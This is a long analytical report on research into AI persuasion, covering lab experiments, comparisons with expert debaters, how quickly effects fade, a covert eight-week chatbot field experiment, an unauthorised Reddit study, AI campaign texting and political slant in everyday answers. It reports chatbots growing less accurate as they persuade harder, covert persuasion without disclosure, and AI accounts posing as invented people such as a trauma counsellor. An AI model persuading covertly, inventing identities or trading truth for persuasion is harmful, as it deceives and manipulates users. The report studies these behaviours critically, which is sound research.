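In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many people had assumed evidence couldn't do. In Myers and Rosenbluth's *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (2025), a New York Times report on later work, Rand said that people ignore unwelcome facts much less than most of us think. The conspiracy study measured beliefs, while most later experiments measure attitudes to policies or candidates. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues found that conversations with AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories.

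It was less clear whether AI systems persuaded people better than humans did. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found seven suitable studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants, and pooled their results. On average, the AI systems were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is no evidence of a difference.

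Results differed considerably across the seven studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of this variation reflected real differences between the studies and the rest chance. When they analysed several features of the studies together, they found that AI systems did better against humans in conversation than with a single written message. But this analysis used five predictors to explain 12 results, and they warn that it may be fitting noise. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than the newer GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

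The finding of rough parity is now largely out of date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and participants in seven only read a message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), also from that spring, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader interact with the AI was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A much larger study soon broadly supported the finding about tailoring but contradicted the one about interaction.

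### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

That larger study was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the example used at the start of this report. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, the figures were 10.5 and 6.9.

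The researchers then measured how much different changes to the AI system added to its effect.

| Change to the AI system | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Picking the reply likeliest to persuade (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking the reply likeliest to persuade (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly chance | 7.3 |
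| Telling it to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving it information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn, the AI system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This worked well on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot and avoid any safeguards that large companies put on theirs.

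Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training, but size had no reliable effect among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, although the two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in the further training OpenAI gave them.

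Personal information helped even less. Since 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for its claims about targeting voters, many people have worried that campaigns will use personal data to find the argument that works on each individual. Some of the AI systems in this study knew the participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it, and nine facts such as their age and party, but no method of using this information added more than a point. Even a chatbot that starts with no information can respond to what someone tells it during the conversation, so the 0.4-point gain measures only the benefit of knowing more in advance.

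The model was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. Two techniques that human persuaders use, moral reframing and deep canvassing, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing recasts an argument to suit the listener's values, and deep canvassing relies on listening and swapping personal experiences.

The AI systems became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across the whole study, a fact-checking model rated 81% of their claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction reduced GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

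When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. They more likely appear because a system that makes a lot of claims runs out of good ones. If so, training a chatbot only to persuade will probably make it less truthful, even if its trainers never wanted it to lie.

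The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and use of personal information would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start and so had more room to move. Under these conditions the AI made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

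A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, tested AI systems on elections, because most people have thought more about whom they want as president than about any one of the 707 policies. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

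*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, puts the American effect at 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now. The shifts were about 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and at least 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

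Campaign research had found the same pattern, with the smallest effects in general elections, where voters already know a lot about the candidates and parties. Most Americans in 2024 already knew a lot about Donald Trump. Even so, the chatbots moved people about four times as far as television advertisements had in recent presidential elections. Rand told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect". The comparison with advertisements also favours the chatbots, because participants had agreed to spend several minutes talking to one, and most people don't give an advertisement that much attention.

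A 3.9-point shift on the scale also doesn't win a candidate 3.9% of the vote, since a Trump supporter who goes from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. Myers and Rosenbluth more usefully report that about one in 25 of the American participants, and one in ten of the Canadians and Poles, said the conversation had moved them from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to doing so. That would be plenty to decide a close election if the change lasted until election day and a campaign could get enough voters to have the conversation.

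Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence, and in one trial this cut their effect by about half. This is better evidence that facts matter than a correlation would be, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbots used them. But a chatbot that refuses to mention any facts probably also seems odd or evasive, which may explain part of the drop. Some of the chatbots' claims were again inaccurate. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, although the researchers had told all of them to be truthful.

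### AI against expert humans

Neither of these studies compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then had a text conversation with either a human persuader or one of several AI systems, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person, but some must have suspected an AI when a 294-word answer arrived in less than a second.

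The first experiment used three groups of human persuaders: a sample of the public, the best performers from a four-round tournament that the researchers had held among 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies by vote and did about eight hours of paid research on them. They could earn up to £1,000 in prizes, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

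| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual did as well as the AI systems' average. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Each person had only a modest number of conversations, so individual estimates are imprecise, and the statistical method pulls them towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than would be expected by chance.

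The coaching took two four-hour sessions, in which debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their effect rose by 1 point, which could easily be chance. The AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points when they were compared only with the AI systems in their own experiment. On the same basis, it had led the uncoached debaters by 6 points, so coaching may have helped a little.

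Matching the AI's message length and speed to the debaters' had a much larger effect. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one. In the second experiment, the researchers made some AI systems write messages of about that length and wait about that long before sending them. These systems' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

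The AI systems won by writing more, faster. They might win by less, or not at all, in a spoken argument, because people talk several times faster than the 34 or so words a minute that the human debaters typed. The software also stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may have slowed people down. They add that the AI systems beat strangers, and might not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts. However, a great deal of political argument now takes place in text between strangers, and a campaign's chatbot would not be made to wait 92 seconds before answering.

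The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. It compared Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, with 18 canvassers from one company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the latest version of the paper, people who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked to a canvasser. The difference in the June version was 10.8 points.

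A donation is harder to dismiss as politeness than a changed rating on a slider. But people can give a sum as small as 50p without changing any belief about the charity. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar way, since they couldn't see or speak to the person they were asking.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that longer, faster messages persuade people because of their claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation, and slowing them down reduced this to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in effect between humans and AI systems.

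The *Levers* study had found much the same. Across its eight instructions, the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, although with so few instructions, the true figure could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation too. When the AI was slowed down, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

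But this evidence shows only that the number of claims is correlated with persuasion. No experiment changed the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and delayed its replies, and either change could have made it less persuasive on its own. The researchers therefore can't be sure that claim density affects persuasion, or say how it would.

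The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion could arise in any of three ways. With 37 claims, there is a higher chance that one of them answers the particular worry that was holding someone back, which would be a fairly respectable reason to change one's mind. A person might instead take the number of claims as a sign that the other side knows the subject, without weighing any of them, a shortcut that often works. Or they might run out of replies and conclude that they have lost the argument, which has little to do with whether the policy is a good one.

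The simplest version of the theory doesn't easily explain the coached debaters' results. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, but only from about three per conversation to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and did no better. So either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else that worked and that counting claims doesn't measure.

Participants could barely tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. This isn't surprising, since a typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, and participants also had to write replies. Locke thought that only "light and evidence" could change opinions, and these experiments mostly support him if "evidence" includes anything that looks like evidence to someone with no time to check it. The experiments are also a problem for the definition of persuasion as offering reasons that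 people can inspect and reject. Participants could reject the AI's conclusion, and many did, but they could do little to inspect the facts behind it. Mercier's open vigilance would have to rely on how plausible each claim sounded, which would be a poor test because language models rarely have difficulty producing plausible claims.

Some AI systems made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. A voter who talks to one of the more accurate systems may therefore end up better informed than if she had talked to a canvasser, but she cannot easily tell which kind she is talking to.

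### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, between five and ten months after most participants' conversations, the researchers invited everyone back to answer the same questions. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of talking to a human from 7.3 points to 0.4. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 to share with Save the Children, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on what they gave.

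About 15% of the AI's effect therefore remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. The researchers hadn't preregistered this survey, and the people who replied may not be typical. But the result fits the earlier studies, in which 33% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. It also fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that the effects of campaigns had usually faded when researchers checked again.

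The AI systems were more persuasive than some of the best debaters in the world, but about six months later the people they had talked to held nearly the same opinions as people who had chatted about something else. This is probably the most reassuring finding in this research. The effect of AI persuasion faded as the effects of other one-off persuasion do, though it was stronger at the start.

Evidence that AI persuasion fades is less reassuring when a campaign can choose its timing, because a chatbot that talks to voters in the last week before an election needs to change their minds for only a few days. It is also weak evidence about people who talk to the same AI system every day. Schein thought new beliefs become stable when other people keep confirming them, and a chatbot could keep confirming them for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether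 repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Researchers have begun to study AI influence outside paid surveys in an eight-week field experiment.

### What an average says about one person

When the researchers divided participants in 14 ways, by features such as age, politics and personality, the AI systems were significantly more persuasive than humans in 46 of the 49 resulting groups. Their advantage was larger among people who had started out opposed to the policy and among those who knew less about it. So the experiments show that these conversations can shift opinion a little in nearly any large group of British adults.

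These experiments don't show that an AI system can make a particular person believe a particular thing. Suppose Priya rates the monarchy at 30 before the conversation and 55 afterwards. Without the conversation, she might still have given 40 the second time. Researchers can use a control group to estimate such changes on average, but they can't observe what Priya would have said. To control her beliefs, the AI would also have to change her mind reliably, on a question someone else had picked, and the change would have to last. An average shift of 13 points that mostly disappears within a year is much weaker than that.

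A government or a campaign may not need control over Priya in particular. If it can expect to move one voter in 25, it doesn't matter much which voter that is. An election result can therefore be vulnerable even when nearly every voter is highly resilient.

The transcripts are more informative about factual inviolability than the averages are. Myers and Rosenbluth describe a Trump supporter in the American experiment who was discussing which candidate was more trustworthy. The chatbot brought up consumer privacy and child protection measures that Harris had backed in California, and the Trump Organization's $1.6 million fine for tax fraud. The supporter wrote that Harris was beginning to look really trustworthy and that "i might just vote her instead".

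The voter heard some relevant facts and drew a reasonable conclusion from them, so nothing overrode his or her judgement. But the chatbot had selected those facts to support a candidate whom the researchers had picked at random. If they had picked the other candidate, the same voter would have heard about Trump keeping his promises on tax cuts and deregulation.

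## Whether the effects appear outside experiments

The Trump supporter who warmed to Harris had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers supplied the chatbot. Most research on AI persuasion relies on what Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call "enforced exposure", in which participants receive the persuasive message whether or not they would have sought it out. Outside a study, people can ignore a campaign's chatbot as easily as they ignore its leaflets. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, acknowledges in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, and that getting people to engage is hard.

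### An eight-week field experiment

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether AI persuades people when nobody makes them discuss the issue with it. Kalla is a political scientist whose work with Broockman showed that campaign contact has little effect in general elections. This preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever participants happened to bring up a particular economic policy, the chatbot argued against the view they already held, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

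Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations.

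The size of the open conversation's effect supports this conclusion, since it shows that the participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. But the covert result has two possible explanations. If only one participant in ten mentioned the policy, and the covert arguments moved each of those people by 0.34 standard deviations, the average over the whole group would be 0.034. It would be the same if everyone mentioned the policy and the covert arguments barely worked.

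If the topic rarely came up, covert persuasion might have a much larger effect on subjects that people often ask about. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters asked. Timing may also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect was probably fresh when participants answered the final questions, while some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old.

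The experiment also tested only one policy and one kind of covert influence. The chatbot waited for the user to raise the subject and always opposed the user's existing view, which is probably the hardest way to shift someone's opinion. A less scrupulous operator could have the chatbot raise the subject, or push people further in the direction they already leaned.

Covert persuasion had a much larger effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment in which about 2,000 people chose an ebook from a real catalogue. When a chatbot actively promoted sponsored titles without any restrictions, 61.2% of people picked one, far more than when a search page or chatbot merely listed those titles first. Everyone had come to choose a book, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for the subject to come up. Few people have firm views about which ebook to choose, so this is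 weak evidence about political persuasion.

Kalla's effect is small, and chance alone could produce a difference of 0.034 with three equal groups of about 1,050 people. If the effect is real, though, it could matter politically. A company could use covert persuasion on all its users at once, and a net change of one user in a hundred could decide a close referendum. The effect would reach about 0.22 standard deviations if it also built up at the same rate for a year without fading, but that is a big assumption because the effects of one-off persuasion usually fade.

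### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so a persuader doesn't have to wait for the topic to arise. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes or seriously challenges their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post replies there. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

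404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts used false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* notes that the researchers read the comments before posting them, so people had approved these lies.

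The forum's moderators found out afterwards and told its users in April 2025. They called the experiment psychological manipulation and objected that nobody had consented and that the forum banned undisclosed AI. They also argued that it was unnecessary, since OpenAI had already used the forum's data without experimenting on its users. In The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, calls the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers answered that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

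Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university defended its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university also promised to review how it assesses such studies. In its statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the university said that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish.

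The headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* includes the claim that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. This figure deserves much less trust than the count of deltas, which the posters awarded in public, because it depends on a comparison with human commenters who weren't randomly assigned to discussions. A human might reply after the poster has lost interest, or leave a one-line joke, while a research team can choose its discussions and write a full reply every time. Without a published paper, outside scientists can't properly check how the researchers allowed for such differences.

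The experiment could also have made the AI look less persuasive than it was, because some of its comments may have had no readers. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's report, says that Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts. Shadowbanning hides an account's posts from other people without telling its owner.

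The Reddit experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that AI comments can change the stated views of people who have asked to be challenged, at least when the AI is allowed to invent personal experiences. It is poor evidence of how much more persuasive the AI was than humans. Posters also award deltas publicly and soon after reading an argument, so a delta can't show what the poster believed a month later, or would have believed after learning that the AI had made up the trauma counsellor.

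### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have to start the conversation themselves. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, some used AI systems to text voters first, answer their questions and sometimes argue for a candidate. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gave a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and the vendor limited the AI to that material. If a voter replied, the campaign could read the whole conversation, and one vendor's system also scored the voter's support from 0 to 100.

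Most people who received the texts never replied. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the AI. The Democratic firm Vector Political reported more than 3 million texts and more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. If so, a few thousand voters spent far longer talking to Vector's AI than laboratory participants spent talking to chatbots.

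These figures show how many people talked to the AI, not how many changed their minds. For a rough estimate, suppose each of Vector's conversations had the 12.9-point effect that AI systems achieved against expert human persuaders. Averaged over all 3 million texts, that would be 12.9 × 1.2%, or about 0.15 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If only 1.9 points remained, as researchers found months later, the average would be about 0.02 points.

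This calculation assumes that each text went to a different person, but some people may have received several. If each recipient got three texts, Vector reached a million people and talked to 3.5% of them, provided that nobody had more than one conversation. The table shows both cases and includes a 3-point effect, which is close to chatbots' average effect on American voters in the 2024 presidential experiment.

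| Effect of each conversation, in points | Average if each voter got one text | Average if each voter got three texts |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The calculation also assumes that texts have no effect on people who don't reply, and that every conversation is an attempt to persuade. Vector says its AI can persuade, but campaigns also use these systems to find out what voters care about. People who reply may be enthusiastic supporters who can't be persuaded much further, or they may be unusually open to discussion. Vector trained its AI in deep canvassing, the technique based on listening. Hackenburg and colleagues found this less effective than simply telling a model to be persuasive. Limiting the AI to campaign material may also leave it with fewer facts to use. The 12.9-point figure is therefore probably too high for these conversations.

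Some votes can change even when the average effect is small. In the 2024 experiment, about one American in 25 said that the conversation had moved them to support the chatbot's candidate. At that rate, 35,000 conversations would win over 1,400 people. They could decide a very close House race if they all lived in one district, but Vector's conversations covered more than one campaign.

The company that runs a chatbot has an advantage over campaigns because its users come to it. If 1.2% of people had a conversation with a text campaign, and each conversation had the same effect as Kalla's open conversation (0.36 standard deviations), the average effect would be about 0.004 standard deviations. Kalla's covert chatbot averaged 0.034, about eight times as much. Covert persuasion could therefore have a larger total effect than a campaign that most people ignore, even though its average effect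 is much smaller than that of a single open conversation.

### AI advertisements and foreign operations

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated advertisements than on conversational AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements and more than $187 million spent promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Republicans sponsored most of them, and Democrats won a landslide. One advertisement showed James Talarico, a Democrat who won his race in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Researchers and strategists thought many of the scenes were too absurd to believe, and that voters may have found the advertisements manipulative.

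These advertisements provide little evidence about chatbots, because a video can't answer a voter's objection, even if AI helped to make it. If the advertisements failed, that would be evidence about cheap video production. The Republicans' defeat doesn't show that they did fail, since the party might have lost by more without them.

Foreign governments also used AI, but they mostly struggled to find an audience. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts to publish over 150,000 posts on X, and more than 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. It targeted American, Israeli and French elections at once. OpenAI reported that an Iran-linked campaign had published about 100 articles under invented names since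 July 2025, mostly about US-Iran relations. American intelligence agencies judged that foreign efforts to sway voters in the midterms were minimal overall.

Earlier operations had done no better. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes OpenAI's first report on the subject, which rated five operations no higher than 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some operators had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

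This evidence is biased because investigators can report only the operations they catch, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may not be publicly known, and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet. A successful operation might look like ordinary people agreeing with one another. But if such operations were common and had a large effect, researchers and intelligence agencies would probably have found some that succeeded.

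### How to explain the gap

Commentators disagree about what the gap between laboratory and real-world results means. Simon, writing in September 2026, thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit what persuasive chatbots can do. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The same money would therefore persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many. That saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect given that the conversation itself costs almost nothing.

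*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people. A chatbot did about as well as a video of human persuasion, and a little over half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, which the research organisation Forethought published in October, Linch (2026) gives a lower estimate of AI's abilities, placing AI persuasion between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, despite the experiments in which AI beat experts. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to a few contrived tests, and is moderately uncertain about the result. The estimate uses a broad definition of persuasion that includes capturing attention, building relationships and changing what a whole society takes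 for granted, so an AI that can win an argument but can't get anyone to listen scores badly.

Tadepalli went further in November, arguing that success in studies doesn't translate into real-world persuasion. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source. He also points out that if Republican AI advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

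Tadepalli is clearly right about attention, but less convincing about the rest. Even likely Trump voters moved towards Harris in the 2024 experiment, and many of them presumably had strong views about Trump. AIhub reports that the researchers attribute such effects to the messages rather than to belief in the AI's authority. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, so the gap between experiments and ordinary life doesn't arise simply because studies measure opinions.

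His claim that AI canvassing "didn't work" relies on Parsi's reply rate of 1.7% and Santalucia's estimate of how many people stay for an hour. Neither number measures persuasion. The reply rate is also hard to interpret without the rate for human volunteers.

Simon's explanation fits the evidence best. When people had a persuasive conversation, as in Kalla's open condition, or asked for arguments, as on r/ChangeMyView, the AI changed minds. The campaigns and foreign operations mostly failed before that point, because they couldn't get people to listen. Many voters in 2026 were therefore protected because they never started such a conversation. We can't infer that they would have kept their beliefs if they had.

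One reply from people who expect larger effects is that the experiments may understate what AI systems can do. Linch compares the Reddit experiment, where GPT-4o reportedly did better than 98% of human users, with OpenAI's test, where paid raters put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. But the raters judged the quality of written arguments, while Reddit users awarded deltas to commenters who changed their minds, sometimes to an AI that had invented a personal history. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from using the model more effectively. It does suggest that tests which forbid lying may underestimate what a dishonest persuader could achieve.

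Another reply is that it is still early. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting. Campaigns may learn to use better messages and choose better targets, and voters may get used to asking chatbots about politics. But novelty could also be helping the campaigns. Some of the 1.7% who replied to Parsi's AI may have been curious about talking to a machine, and may not reply when every candidate has one.

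The strongest reply to Tadepalli is that election results are too crude to reveal diffuse influence. Suppose AI conversations switched one vote in 800 from one party to the other across a whole state. The gap between the parties would change by a quarter of a percentage point, which could decide a very close race, but nobody could see the change when polls were wrong by four points for other reasons. The midterms are therefore evidence against AI persuasion powerful enough to produce a large swing, but not against effects of the size that the reach calculation suggests, or against slower harms such as loss of trust in institutions. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes in Singapore, told CNA that he considers loss of trust the bigger threat and that election results can't capture it.

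A campaign could learn much more by copying the method Kalla and Broockman used with canvassers. When a voter replies to a text, the campaign could randomly assign the AI to argue for the candidate or talk about something else, and later use a separate survey to ask both groups how they plan to vote. If only one in ten of the people in Vector's 35,000 conversations answered the survey, each group would still have 1,750 people, which is probably enough to detect an effect of 3 points.

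## Influence through everyday use of chatbots

Campaigns find it hard to get people to talk to their chatbots, but people already use ChatGPT by choice. OpenAI reported that it had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. People ask chatbots about work, money, health, history and quarrels with friends. In most of these conversations, nobody has instructed the chatbot to promote a view, but it can still affect what people believe through what its answers emphasise and how readily it agrees with them.

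### Slant in ordinary answers

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's account, and the rest read one by GPT-4o. The researchers either told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher (the default version) or gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

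Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average score was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default AI summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries moved opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, or 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, about half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries.

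This result is fragile. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analysed each group separately. The experiment covered only two events and measured opinions straight after reading. Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, so we can't tell from the comparison which account was better balanced. But GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to many similar events that the researchers didn't test on readers, so the slant in its writing was probably not specific to these two. Checking the facts wouldn't have helped readers notice the slant, because the facts were right.

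A slight slant in a chatbot's answers might matter more if people encounter it every day. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments in which people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

ChatGPT can also remember earlier conversations and use them to tailor its answers. Princeton CITP studied how this affected political information in the last days before the 2026 midterms. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each person's account the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without information on which answers had used memory.

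With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. Compared with answers without memory, 19% were at least a point closer to the user's party, but 14% were at least a point further away. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mainly from emphasis. For example, 48% of answers to Democratic users named the Republican candidate first when memory was on, compared with 56% when it was off.

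These results are preliminary, and the shift for Republican users, taken alone, could be due to chance. The 0.10 measures the shift in the answers, not in users' opinions. The effect on opinions is probably smaller, since people rarely adopt the whole slant of what they read.

A default slant pushes all users in the same direction, so it could favour one party. A personalised slant pulls Democrats and Republicans apart, so it might hardly change an election result but still leave neighbours with different accounts of the same rally. The answers varied most with memory when the questions were about local election news.

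### What agreement does to judgement

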